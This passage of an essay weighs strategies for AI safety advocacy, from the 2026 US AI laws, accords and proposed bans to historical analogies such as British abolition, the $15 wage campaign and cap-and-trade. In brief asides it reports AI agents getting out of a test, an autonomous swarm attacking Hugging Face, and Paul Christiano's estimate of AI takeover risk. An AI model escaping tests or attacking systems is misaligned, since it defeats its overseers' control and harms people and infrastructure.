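California has since regained some of what it gave up. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed two more laws around the end of the summer. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Revanur notes that Illinois has also passed an audit requirement.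 She thinks each state's law makes the next one easier, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent.

The best evidence so far for the ratchet in AI policy is that a governor who had vetoed a bill with outside audits signed a law without them a year later, and within another year signed one that introduced outside assessment. Neither of the 2026 laws restores the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and neither seems to restore its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

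Strengthening laws step by step is also slow. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That would be between March and September 2027, before California's independent organisations have to be in place. Newsom also signed an executive order in September 2026 to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, which suggests that he too found the timetable too slow.

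### A licensing bill and a ban

The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, made a large request of Congress while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. In April 2024, it published a complete draft bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful AI models, with authority to stop dangerous work in an emergency. The bill would also have increased developers' liability for harm. The group spent much of its time explaining the proposal to congressional staff, but no member introduced it.

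In 2025, the group ran out of money and closed. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had argued that the field employed about three researchers for every advocate and ought to reverse the ratio. The closure shows that donors wouldn't fund the work, but not that Congress would never have accepted the bill. Donors may have judged the bill hopeless. But if Douglas is right that funding pulls the movement towards the inside game, a group that asked for licences would have struggled to raise money even with a sound plan.

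Green-Lowe hadn't expected Congress to pass the bill soon. The group mainly wanted to have a finished text for legislators to use after a crisis, and to know the staff who would have to defend it. A crisis of roughly the kind the group had prepared for came in the summer of 2026, about a year after it closed. Green-Lowe also advised advocates to insist on co-sponsors from both parties, and thought Biden's executive order had been a mistake partly because only one party supported it.

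By then, others were asking for more than licences. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. It would also halt development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

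The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts of the definition would be hard to enforce. AI models already exceed human ability at many tasks, so a regulator would have to decide how many tasks a model must beat humans at to qualify. And no regulator could safely test whether a model could disempower humanity. The pause may be the more important provision because it would apply while officials worked out the tests.

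Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These employees endorsed a ban as well as a warning, which most people who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book had not done.

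The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, because many Democrats want something less sweeping and President Trump could veto it. So far, its main effect may have been on the Democratic Party. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and several likely presidential candidates released AI plans around the same time. The candidates might have done so without the bill, since an election was coming and AI was in the news every day.

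It's also hard to credit the bill with making moderate proposals more attractive. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already negotiating a bipartisan safety bill by 10 September, nearly two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled theirs, according to LaCasse. People close to those talks called the bipartisan bill the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the midterms. No such legislation passed by then, and neither the bipartisan bill nor the ban became law in 2026.

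### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on about 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators at once, whatever its competitors did. The limits on pace would need other companies to agree, and some would need government help to be legal.

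The evaluators were the easiest part to accept. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman said OpenAI would do the same and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also liked the idea. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Both said that companies could look after safety individually, and Huang added that "we don't need any new laws". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering.

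By November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed training runs. But the companies chose how far to cooperate. White reports that at about the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic decided not to give its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. A law would add something to the companies' promises, because a company can sincerely support outside scrutiny and still refuse a particular examiner.

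Anthropic's evaluators are the strongest example of a request that led to quick action, but Amodei runs the company that acted, and an advocate outside the industry can't commit Anthropic to anything. Amodei's account of the danger was also milder than Soares's. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong, an extra year or two would be much less useful than he expects.

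### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

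Meta and Nvidia signed the accord two weeks after rejecting Amodei's slowdown, which suggests that the accord demands little. It includes outside evaluation, the part of his plan that his rivals had found easiest to accept, but doesn't limit how fast a company can improve its models.

The signers also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, J.D. Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Some advocates fear that a small measure lets officials feel they have dealt with the problem, and these reactions are a very clear example. But the accord also mentions future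 "laws or regulations", which leaves Congress a way to go further.

In early December, the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because a company will either have an auditor in January or not. If it doesn't, the government can embarrass it but can't fine it for breaking the accord.

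The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, is broader and vaguer. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A safety group complained that the call was too weak (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

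The complaint is fair, because a company can comply with the call by deciding that testing isn't appropriate. Shared warnings could still be useful, since a company that learns how a rival's agents got out of a test can check its own. But if superintelligence needs a worldwide ban, an agreement without the United States and China does almost nothing to bring one about. Amodei mentions a small step between those two countries, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has begun setting up with China.

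### How much came from advocacy

Officials and executives changed their positions considerably in 2026, and events may deserve more of the credit than advocates of any kind. Faster AI self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's mind. In June, he had already written that the danger had become undeniable because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking threatened banks and critical infrastructure. Basu describes the White House Accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. The Republican senator Josh Hawley planned an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and sent Altman 16 questions about it.

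Soares suspected that SB 1047 had helped harden Cruz against AI regulation, but two years later Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat. If SB 1047 did harden him, the effect wasn't permanent, so a failed bill may do less lasting damage than either Soares or advocates of modest demands fear.

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, largely prompted those negotiations, according to the people who described them. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, and that things might be out of control by the end of 2027. This is the kind of blunt warning that Soares recommends, but a campaigner who says the same thing can't expect the same response. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, which is much stronger evidence of sincerity than anything a lobbyist can offer.

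Dates help to separate, roughly, the effect of campaigning from the effect of dramatic incidents. Before the summer of 2026, advocates had won SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and ControlAI had collected more than a hundred signatures from British lawmakers. Campaigning could evidently produce disclosure laws and public concern without a dramatic incident. Mandatory outside assessment in California, evaluators inside companies, delayed training runs and a presidential agreement all came during or after that summer, which suggests that campaigning alone had not been enough to get them.

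But officials' responses to the attack at Hugging Face built on earlier work. McNerney had introduced SB 813 in early 2025, more than a year before the attack, and SB 1047 had included outside audits in 2024. Independent researchers also helped investigate the attack, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, was due to brief senators on the dangers of AI in September. Without people able to explain the attack, senators might have treated it like the many other hacks they hear about every year.

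It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the change came from advocacy. If a law needs both a shock and a finished proposal, removing either one removes the whole law, so either could be given all the credit. Advocates can't arrange the shock, but they can decide which proposal is ready when it comes. In California, independent assessment was ready because McNerney had spent a year and a half on it. In Washington, companies had promises to offer at once, while Congress was still negotiating a bill.

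By early December 2026, the main requests had led to the following results.

| Request | Outcome | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: shutdown capability, audits, no unreasonably dangerous releases | Passed in 2024, then vetoed | None |
| SB 53: published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | State law, with fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act: originally a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Signed in 2025 as a disclosure law | State law from January 2027, with fines up to $3 million |
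| SB 813 and AB 1405: independent assessors and registered auditors | Signed in 2026 | State law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill: federal licences | Never introduced; the group closed in 2025 | None |
| Sanders and Casar bill: a ban on superintelligence and a pause | Unveiled in September 2026, with long odds | None unless it passes |
| Amodei's call: evaluators, then coordinated limits on pace | Evaluators at Anthropic, a promise from OpenAI, some delays | Voluntary |
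| White House Accord: internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | Six companies signed; auditors due by 31 December | "Morally binding" only |
| Paris Call: outside testing and shared warnings | Six countries and ten companies signed | Voluntary, with no deadlines |

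## Whether small wins led to larger ones in other movements

California has won back some of what it gave up to get SB 53, but a couple of years in one state is a short record. Older movements offer decades of evidence on whether small wins lead to the larger goal or take its place. The British campaign against slavery lasted half a century, and people who favour small requests and people who favour large ones can both cite parts of it in support.

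### Ending the slave trade first

In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. They could oppose slavery in the British colonies, or only the trade that carried captive Africans there. Only Granville Sharp wanted to oppose slavery itself, and the committee chose the trade. Thomas Clarkson, another member, later wrote that Parliament clearly had power over shipping, whereas freeing people whom planters legally owned would start a fight about property and the colonies' right to govern themselves. The committee also expected that banning the trade would gradually lead to freedom, because planters who couldn't buy replacements would have to treat enslaved people better.

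Even the narrower request was very large. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation, and in 1791 the House of Commons rejected a ban by 163 votes to 88. The following year, campaigners delivered 519 petitions. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion for abolition, and the Commons passed the amended motion by 230 to 85. MPs then chose 1796 as the final date, but the House of Lords never agreed. British ships carried roughly half a million more Africans across the Atlantic before the trade ended. Historians still argue about whether the motion could have passed without Dundas's amendment.

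The breakthrough came in 1806 with an indirect measure, a bill drafted by the lawyer James Stephen that stopped British ships from supplying captives to the colonies of France and its allies. Britain was at war with France, so the bill looked patriotic, and its supporters said little about their real aim. It ended perhaps two-thirds of the British slave trade. Concealing their motive did the campaigners no visible harm, and a year later the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to ban the rest.

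*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) looks for lessons for people who want to end animal farming. It recommends a major campaign for a measure that would significantly curtail the industry but that the public would accept more readily than ending it. The ban on the slave trade fits that description. It was a smaller demand than emancipation, but it would not have seemed small at the time.

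### What the ban left undone

The 1807 law did not free anyone already enslaved in the colonies. Recovered Histories' *Abolition and Emancipation* describes how slavers evaded it, for example by trading with countries that had no such law. The better treatment the committee had predicted did not follow. In the month the ban became law, Earl Percy proposed freeing children born to enslaved mothers in future. William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament, opposed this as premature. No national society took up emancipation for another sixteen years.

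The Quaker pamphleteer Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), thought the ban on the slave trade had helped weaken the movement against slavery. Many people had given up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s, but they abandoned the boycott after the ban because they assumed slavery would soon end too.

The ban did help the later campaign for emancipation. Merchants who had lived off the slave trade no longer had a reason to defend it. To detect smuggling, abolitionists also pressed for official registers of everyone enslaved in the colonies, beginning with Trinidad in 1812. The registers later showed that the enslaved population of the sugar colonies was shrinking, and Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor in Parliament, used the figures as proof of how deadly slavery was. A reporting rule had produced some of the best evidence for emancipation, though this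 took nearly twenty years.

### The demand for immediate emancipation

In 1823, campaigners founded the Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery. Buxton asked Parliament to free children born after a certain date, which would have left their parents enslaved for life. George Canning, who led the government in the Commons, instead offered a plan to improve conditions and left most of the colonies to carry it out. Planters controlled the colonial assemblies, which mostly refused or stalled.

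Heyrick had expected gradualism to fail because people are angriest when they first learn of an evil, and a plan that takes decades would outlast the anger needed to complete it. She thought slaveholders must have invented "the senseless cry of gradual emancipation" to breed "gradual indifference". She was probably wrong about who invented it, since by her own account nearly all abolitionists sincerely believed in it.

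In 1830, a women's anti-slavery society in Birmingham threatened to withhold its donation until the national society dropped the word "gradual", and the national society did so within weeks. In 1831, some impatient members set up the Agency Committee, which paid lecturers to tour the country and demand immediate emancipation. It also asked parliamentary candidates to pledge their support, and more than 100 of those who pledged won seats in the 1832 election. The next summer, Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

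Campaigners asked for gradual abolition for seven years and achieved little, then switched to asking for immediate abolition and got a law three years later. But other events in those three years may also have helped. Up to 60,000 enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the authorities' brutal response shocked the British public. Animal Charity Evaluators, which has studied abolition for lessons about animal advocacy, thinks such uprisings played little part in the victory of 1807, but that one in Demerara, before the Jamaican uprising, helped turn British opinion towards emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 also abolished many of the tiny constituencies that had given the planters' allies their seats. The demand for immediate abolition might have failed without the Jamaican uprising and the Reform Act, which might also have been enough for a gradual demand to succeed.

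The campaigners also got much less than they had asked for. The government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of what it spent in a year, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Only children under six became free at once, in August 1834. Most other enslaved people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, unpaid for most of the week.

Advocates of modest requests can point out that Parliament would never have considered emancipation in 1787, and accepted it in 1833 only because the government bought off the slave owners. In reply, those who favour large requests can say that the compromise came from campaigners who had asked for everything. The committee's choice of target seems less open to criticism than the long silence after it succeeded. Joseph Sturge, a founder of the Agency Committee, didn't repeat that mistake. He went to the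 West Indies to document the abuses of apprenticeship and campaigned against it at home, and it ended in 1838, two years early.

### Fifteen dollars an hour

On 29 November 2012, about 200 fast-food workers in New York walked off the job to demand a union and $15 an hour, more than double the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A few months later, President Obama proposed raising the federal minimum to $9, and he then backed $10.10.

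Voters in SeaTac, a small city near Seattle, approved a $15 minimum wage in 2013. Seattle followed in 2014, and California and New York in 2016. In 2020, 61% of Florida's voters approved a $15 minimum wage in the same election in which the state voted for Donald Trump. The National Employment Law Project, which supports higher minimum wages, estimated in 2022 that the campaign for $15 had helped 26 million workers win raises worth $150 billion.

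Congress passed neither a $10.10 minimum wage nor a $15 one, and the federal minimum stayed at $7.25. The $10.10 bill came closer, with 54 Senate votes in 2014, six short of what it needed to overcome a filibuster. A $15 amendment got 42 in 2021. The $15 request succeeded elsewhere because the campaign could take it to other decision-makers, which a movement that needs a single national decision can't do. After a refusal in Congress, organisers could go to Seattle, where the pivotal voter was far more sympathetic, and then show Californians that Seattle's restaurants had survived.

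The states also phased in the $15 minimum slowly. California's minimum reached $15 for large employers in January 2022, when inflation had reduced its value to about $12.30 in 2012 dollars. The demand for a union went largely unmet. But in 2023 California set a $20 minimum for large fast-food chains and created a council that could raise it, so in that state the first win did lead to a bigger one.

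### A climate bill that began with concessions

The 2009 campaign for an American climate law took nearly the opposite approach. Big environmental groups worked out a cap-and-trade plan with large corporations before Congress took it up, through a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total carbon emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. The groups hoped that a bill with business support would attract Republicans and Democrats from coal states. The House passed a version by 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

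The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blamed the strategy. The coalition's corporations could bargain for a favourable bill while their trade associations lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such fallback, because the coalition would collapse if they campaigned for something tougher, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters. The Republicans they were trying to reach had also already moved away from them. On the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale of environmental voting, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010.

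Ordinary voters had little reason to defend the bill. In one poll, only 24% said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million, much less than the climate campaign did, on a national network of local groups. It demanded a government insurance plan that went further than many Democrats wanted. When it couldn't get that, it dropped the demand in the final weeks and kept pressing for the rest. It also had members in the right districts when the bill nearly died.

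Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups in USCAP, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that Skocpol was blaming the most effective part of the campaign. Pooley thinks the business coalition was the main reason the bill passed the House, and that the accompanying public campaign was well conceived but badly executed. But he acknowledges that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out of the fight because the bill didn't excite them. Asking for less can lose the support of groups like these, and a count of legislators doesn't include that loss.

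In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol rejected the idea that the bill had nearly passed. More than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out a procedure that would have let it pass with 51 votes instead of 60.

Other critics doubt that any strategy would have worked. Skocpol favoured "cap and dividend", which would return most of the money from permits to citizens in equal cheques, but Time magazine saw no path to 60 votes for that either. Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?* that defenders of the status quo usually win in Congress, so a narrow defeat doesn't show that the losing side made a mistake. In *Learning from past climate policy failures*, the economist Kyle Meng reports that he and fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying by publicly listed companies cut the bill's chance of becoming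 law by 13 percentage points, even though its drafters had tried hard to please companies.

The episode is good evidence that early concessions to an industry don't guarantee an end to its opposition. It is weaker evidence for asking for more, because Skocpol's alternative was a simpler bill with visible benefits and organised public support, not a stricter bill. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that partial measures helped in health care but are less clearly useful on a problem with a time limit, and that a low carbon price introduced after a long delay would achieve less than one introduced a decade or two earlier.

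### Cage-free eggs

Limited requests have had their clearest success in animal welfare. Groups such as the Humane League and Mercy For Animals asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, even though many of the groups' staff would like people to stop eating eggs. McDonald's agreed in 2015 to make the change in its American restaurants within ten years, and finished early. Hundreds of companies made similar promises. The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from roughly one in ten in the mid-2010s to about four in ten by 2024.

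In the campaign against cages for hens, a small win might have prevented a larger one. In 2011, the Humane Society of the United States and the main egg producers' association agreed to seek a federal law that would nearly double each hen's space but keep them in larger, "enriched" cages. The law would have overridden stricter state rules. Some animal advocates opposed it for entrenching cages, beef and pork producers opposed it for setting a precedent, and Congress never passed it. Within a few years, companies were promising to get rid of cages entirely.

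The European Union did adopt that compromise. It banned bare cages from 2012 but allowed enriched ones, which farmers spent heavily on. More than a third of the EU's hens still live in cages. In 2021, after 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a full phase-out, but it missed that deadline. Farmers who have just bought new equipment have a strong reason to resist a rule that would make them scrap it.

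The American wins led to further requests. California's voters restricted cages in 2008 and passed a clearer and stricter law in 2018. The same groups then asked companies for better treatment of chickens raised for meat, which costs more, and many companies that agreed are behind schedule. Americans also eat more chicken per person than they did when the egg campaigns began. The campaigns have improved the lives of a great many hens, but they haven't visibly brought the end of animal farming closer.

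A former Humane League employee has compared these campaigns with the call for an AI pause. The employee thought moderate requests had won over the public and made companies and policymakers willing to act. The employee expected such requests to have the same effect on companies and policymakers in AI safety but, without more polling, was unsure whether they would win over the public.

### When a weak measure displaces a strong one

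David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested directly whether a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one. The strong measure in most of their six experiments was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a "nudge", a rule that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both measures, but the order varied between participants.

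| Strong policy | Weak measure | Support without the weak measure, or before it | Support alongside the weak measure, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Green electricity default | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Green electricity default | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Pension savings default | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, judged by public policy graduates | Green electricity default | 76% | 59% |
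| Larger Social Security programme | Pension savings default | 59% | 41% |

Participants could choose both measures, but many chose only the nudge. The pension default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have felt that the nudge had dealt with climate change. The effect appeared even among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced public policy. But in one of the experiments, support for the tax fell by only about 8 points, which could have been chance.

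The last experiment tested ways to keep the nudge from reducing support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge fell from 82% to 79% when participants were told its effect would be small, a difference that could easily be chance.

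Although considering the nudge reduced support for the tax, considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86% in the largest experiment. An advocate who wants both therefore has reason to raise the strong measure first, or at least to admit how little the weak one will do.

These were hypothetical choices, made in a few minutes on a questionnaire. A real law can change what people want over years, and it can create jobs, officials and companies that depend on it.

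### Early climate measures that made later ones easier

Research on policy sequencing examines those slower effects. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany and California to show how governments can choose early measures that remove obstacles to stricter ones later. These obstacles include high costs, opposition from groups that would lose out, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without doing their share.

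In 1991, Germany began guaranteeing a price to anyone who supplied renewable electricity to the grid, and in 2000 it made the guarantee much more generous. The policy was an expensive way to cut emissions, but it created wind and solar businesses that lobbied for more support, and German demand helped manufacturers learn to make solar panels cheaply. The world price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, which made stricter climate targets affordable in countries that had never paid for the early panels. California had an experienced air pollution agency and decades of efficiency standards before it started its carbon market in 2013.

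Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* explains that the order of climate measures matters because at first no strong group benefits from climate policy, while powerful companies stand to lose from it. The first measures should therefore support investment that creates new groups with an interest in the next measure. By this standard, a small law that annoys an industry and benefits nobody in particular is a poor first step, even if it passes easily.

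A government can also plan the second step while taking the first. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, recommends that Germany link closing some coal plants by regulation in the next few years to a higher carbon price in the following decade. Without the higher price, the closures might have no lasting effect on total emissions.

Two countries' histories could be coincidence. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones. A country whose voters care about the climate will probably adopt both, and any government is likely to adopt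 the easier policies first.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 has since tested the theory in the United States. It relied on subsidies rather than a carbon price, and most of the factories and power projects that followed went to districts with Republican representatives. According to the theory, those representatives should have defended the law. But in 2025, a Republican Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power and ended those for electric cars, though it kept much of the support for nuclear power and batteries. Three years may have been too short for the new industries to become powerful, or party loyalty may have outweighed local interests.

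### Telling a stepping stone from a substitute

A small win seems more likely to lead to a larger one when it leaves people or tools that the next campaign can use. The slave registers gave Buxton evidence, and German subsidies created companies that wanted more of them. By contrast, a nudge that switches people's electricity supplier doesn't create a group that would fight for a carbon tax.

The effect on opponents matters as much. The 1807 ban put slave merchants out of business, so they had nothing left to defend in 1833. Europe's enriched cages, by contrast, gave farmers a new investment to protect. A first law can also block the next one, as the American egg bill would have done by overriding state laws.

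Anthis and Anthis conclude that small reforms are likely to produce more momentum than complacency if advocates present them as steps towards ending the whole institution and don't exaggerate how much they help. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's last experiment supports the advice not to exaggerate. Anthis and Anthis add a condition that advocates can't count on, which is that the industry fails to carry the reform out fully. For example, the planters' refusal to improve conditions after 1823 wrecked the gradual programme, but it also convinced many abolitionists that no gradual programme could succeed.

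This evidence comes from a handful of cases, most of which became famous because of how they ended. Suppose that 80 of 100 movements start with a small request and 20 with a large one, and that one in ten of each group succeeds. Then 8 of the successful movements will have started small and 2 will have started large. Someone who studies only the successes will find that 80% started small and may conclude that starting small improves the odds, although it made no difference.

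Researchers study small wins less often when no larger win follows. In 1963, after years of protest about radioactive fallout, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. Supporters called the agreement a first step. Fallout declined, and so did the protests. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than it had before. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996, and it has never come into force.

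## When a smaller request is right, and when it misleads

Anyone who listened to supporters of the 1963 test ban treaty knew they wanted more, but an official who hears an AI advocate praise a reporting law often can't tell whether the advocate wants anything else.

### Whether asking for less is lying

Leahy and Alfour say that people who hide their beliefs are lying if others will predictably end up believing something false, whatever the speaker intended. Elsewhere in the essay, they use a narrower test, under which people lie if their main purpose in speaking is to make others think they believe something else.

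Suppose an advocate praises a reporting law because she thinks it would help, and a senator wrongly concludes that she considers it enough. If she could have predicted his mistake, she has lied by the test of predictable effects, but not by the test of purpose, because she wasn't trying to mislead him.

One commenter objected that most people would call this misleading, or at worst lying by omission, and that omissions aren't obviously as bad as false statements. Another reader called the objection pedantic and regretted that the most popular comment was about the essay's wording. The word probably matters little to the senator. If he later finds out that she let him believe something false, he won't trust her more just because each of her sentences was true.

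The same commenter's better objection was a comparison with someone who campaigns for a $15 minimum wage without hiding a preference for $20. The comparison is convincing for wages, partly because a voter who mistakes $15 for the goal makes only a small error. A rise from the federal minimum of $7.25 to $15 goes about 61% of the way to $20. For an advocate who thinks only a ban would prevent extinction, a reporting law may go almost none of the way. An official who mistakes that law for her goal will think he has dealt with the danger when he has barely reduced it.

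A workable rule is that an advocate can honestly ask for her second choice if she doesn't present it as enough and states her goal when asked. She can leave the goal out of a slogan or a two-minute phone call with an official. But if the official says "so that takes care of it", she has to correct him, because staying silent would imply that the law she asked for is enough. If she doesn't know what would be enough, she can say so.

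METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) meets the first half of the rule. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, called these policies a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". Holden Karnofsky met the second half with *We're Not Ready*, which he wrote in response to people who told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause.

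The rule doesn't settle every complaint. Leahy and Alfour also objected that the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" made a halt look extreme, and an advocate can make a halt look extreme even when she is open about her own goal.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a related difficulty long before advocates argued about AI. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, quotes him saying that scientists who want to win public support need media coverage, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and say little about their doubts. He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

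Critics used the passage against him. In March 1996, Julian Simon, a critic of environmental warnings, quoted Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had never said this, and that Simon had admitted the mistake to the editor after the issue went to print. He added that even the wording Simon now called correct was taken out of context and misrepresented his views.

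Schneider was describing a temptation to exaggerate, whereas an AI advocate in a legislator's office is more often tempted to play the danger down. In both cases, the speaker chooses how to describe the danger based on the effect it will have. But an advocate can make a request smaller without saying anything she doesn't believe, because a request doesn't describe anything. Much of the supposed conflict between honesty and effectiveness disappears if she asks for less without also understating the danger.

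### What Christiano said in 2023 and 2026

Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano for what they called the "loudest silence" on stopping AI. Christiano had developed the method of training AI models on human ratings of their answers and had helped refine responsible scaling policies. He published his views on a pause at almost the same time as their criticism, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023).

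He wrote that a lasting, enforced worldwide pause that also covered some kinds of computer hardware would reduce the risk further than even very good scaling policies. But he thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He guessed that a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold, though he told a sceptical reader that this assumed international regulation as well. He also granted that people could reasonably object to private companies causing even a 1% risk of extinction. This is honest second-best advocacy, because he said the stronger measure would do more and explained why he backed the weaker one.

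His readers disagreed about how often advocates should say such things. One wanted anyone who considers a global pause ideal to say so in every detailed policy statement, though not on bumper stickers, because a stop is much less likely if influential people don't know that experts would prefer it. Another feared "purity-testing", in which scientists must endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory. The first reader replied that saying a policy would solve the problem doesn't amount to endorsing it. That seems right, and the statement takes only a sentence in a long briefing paper. Honesty requires advocates to say this at least when asked, but an official who is new to AI may not know enough to ask.

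In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, public talks in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he also saw meaningful risks within the next six to 12 months.

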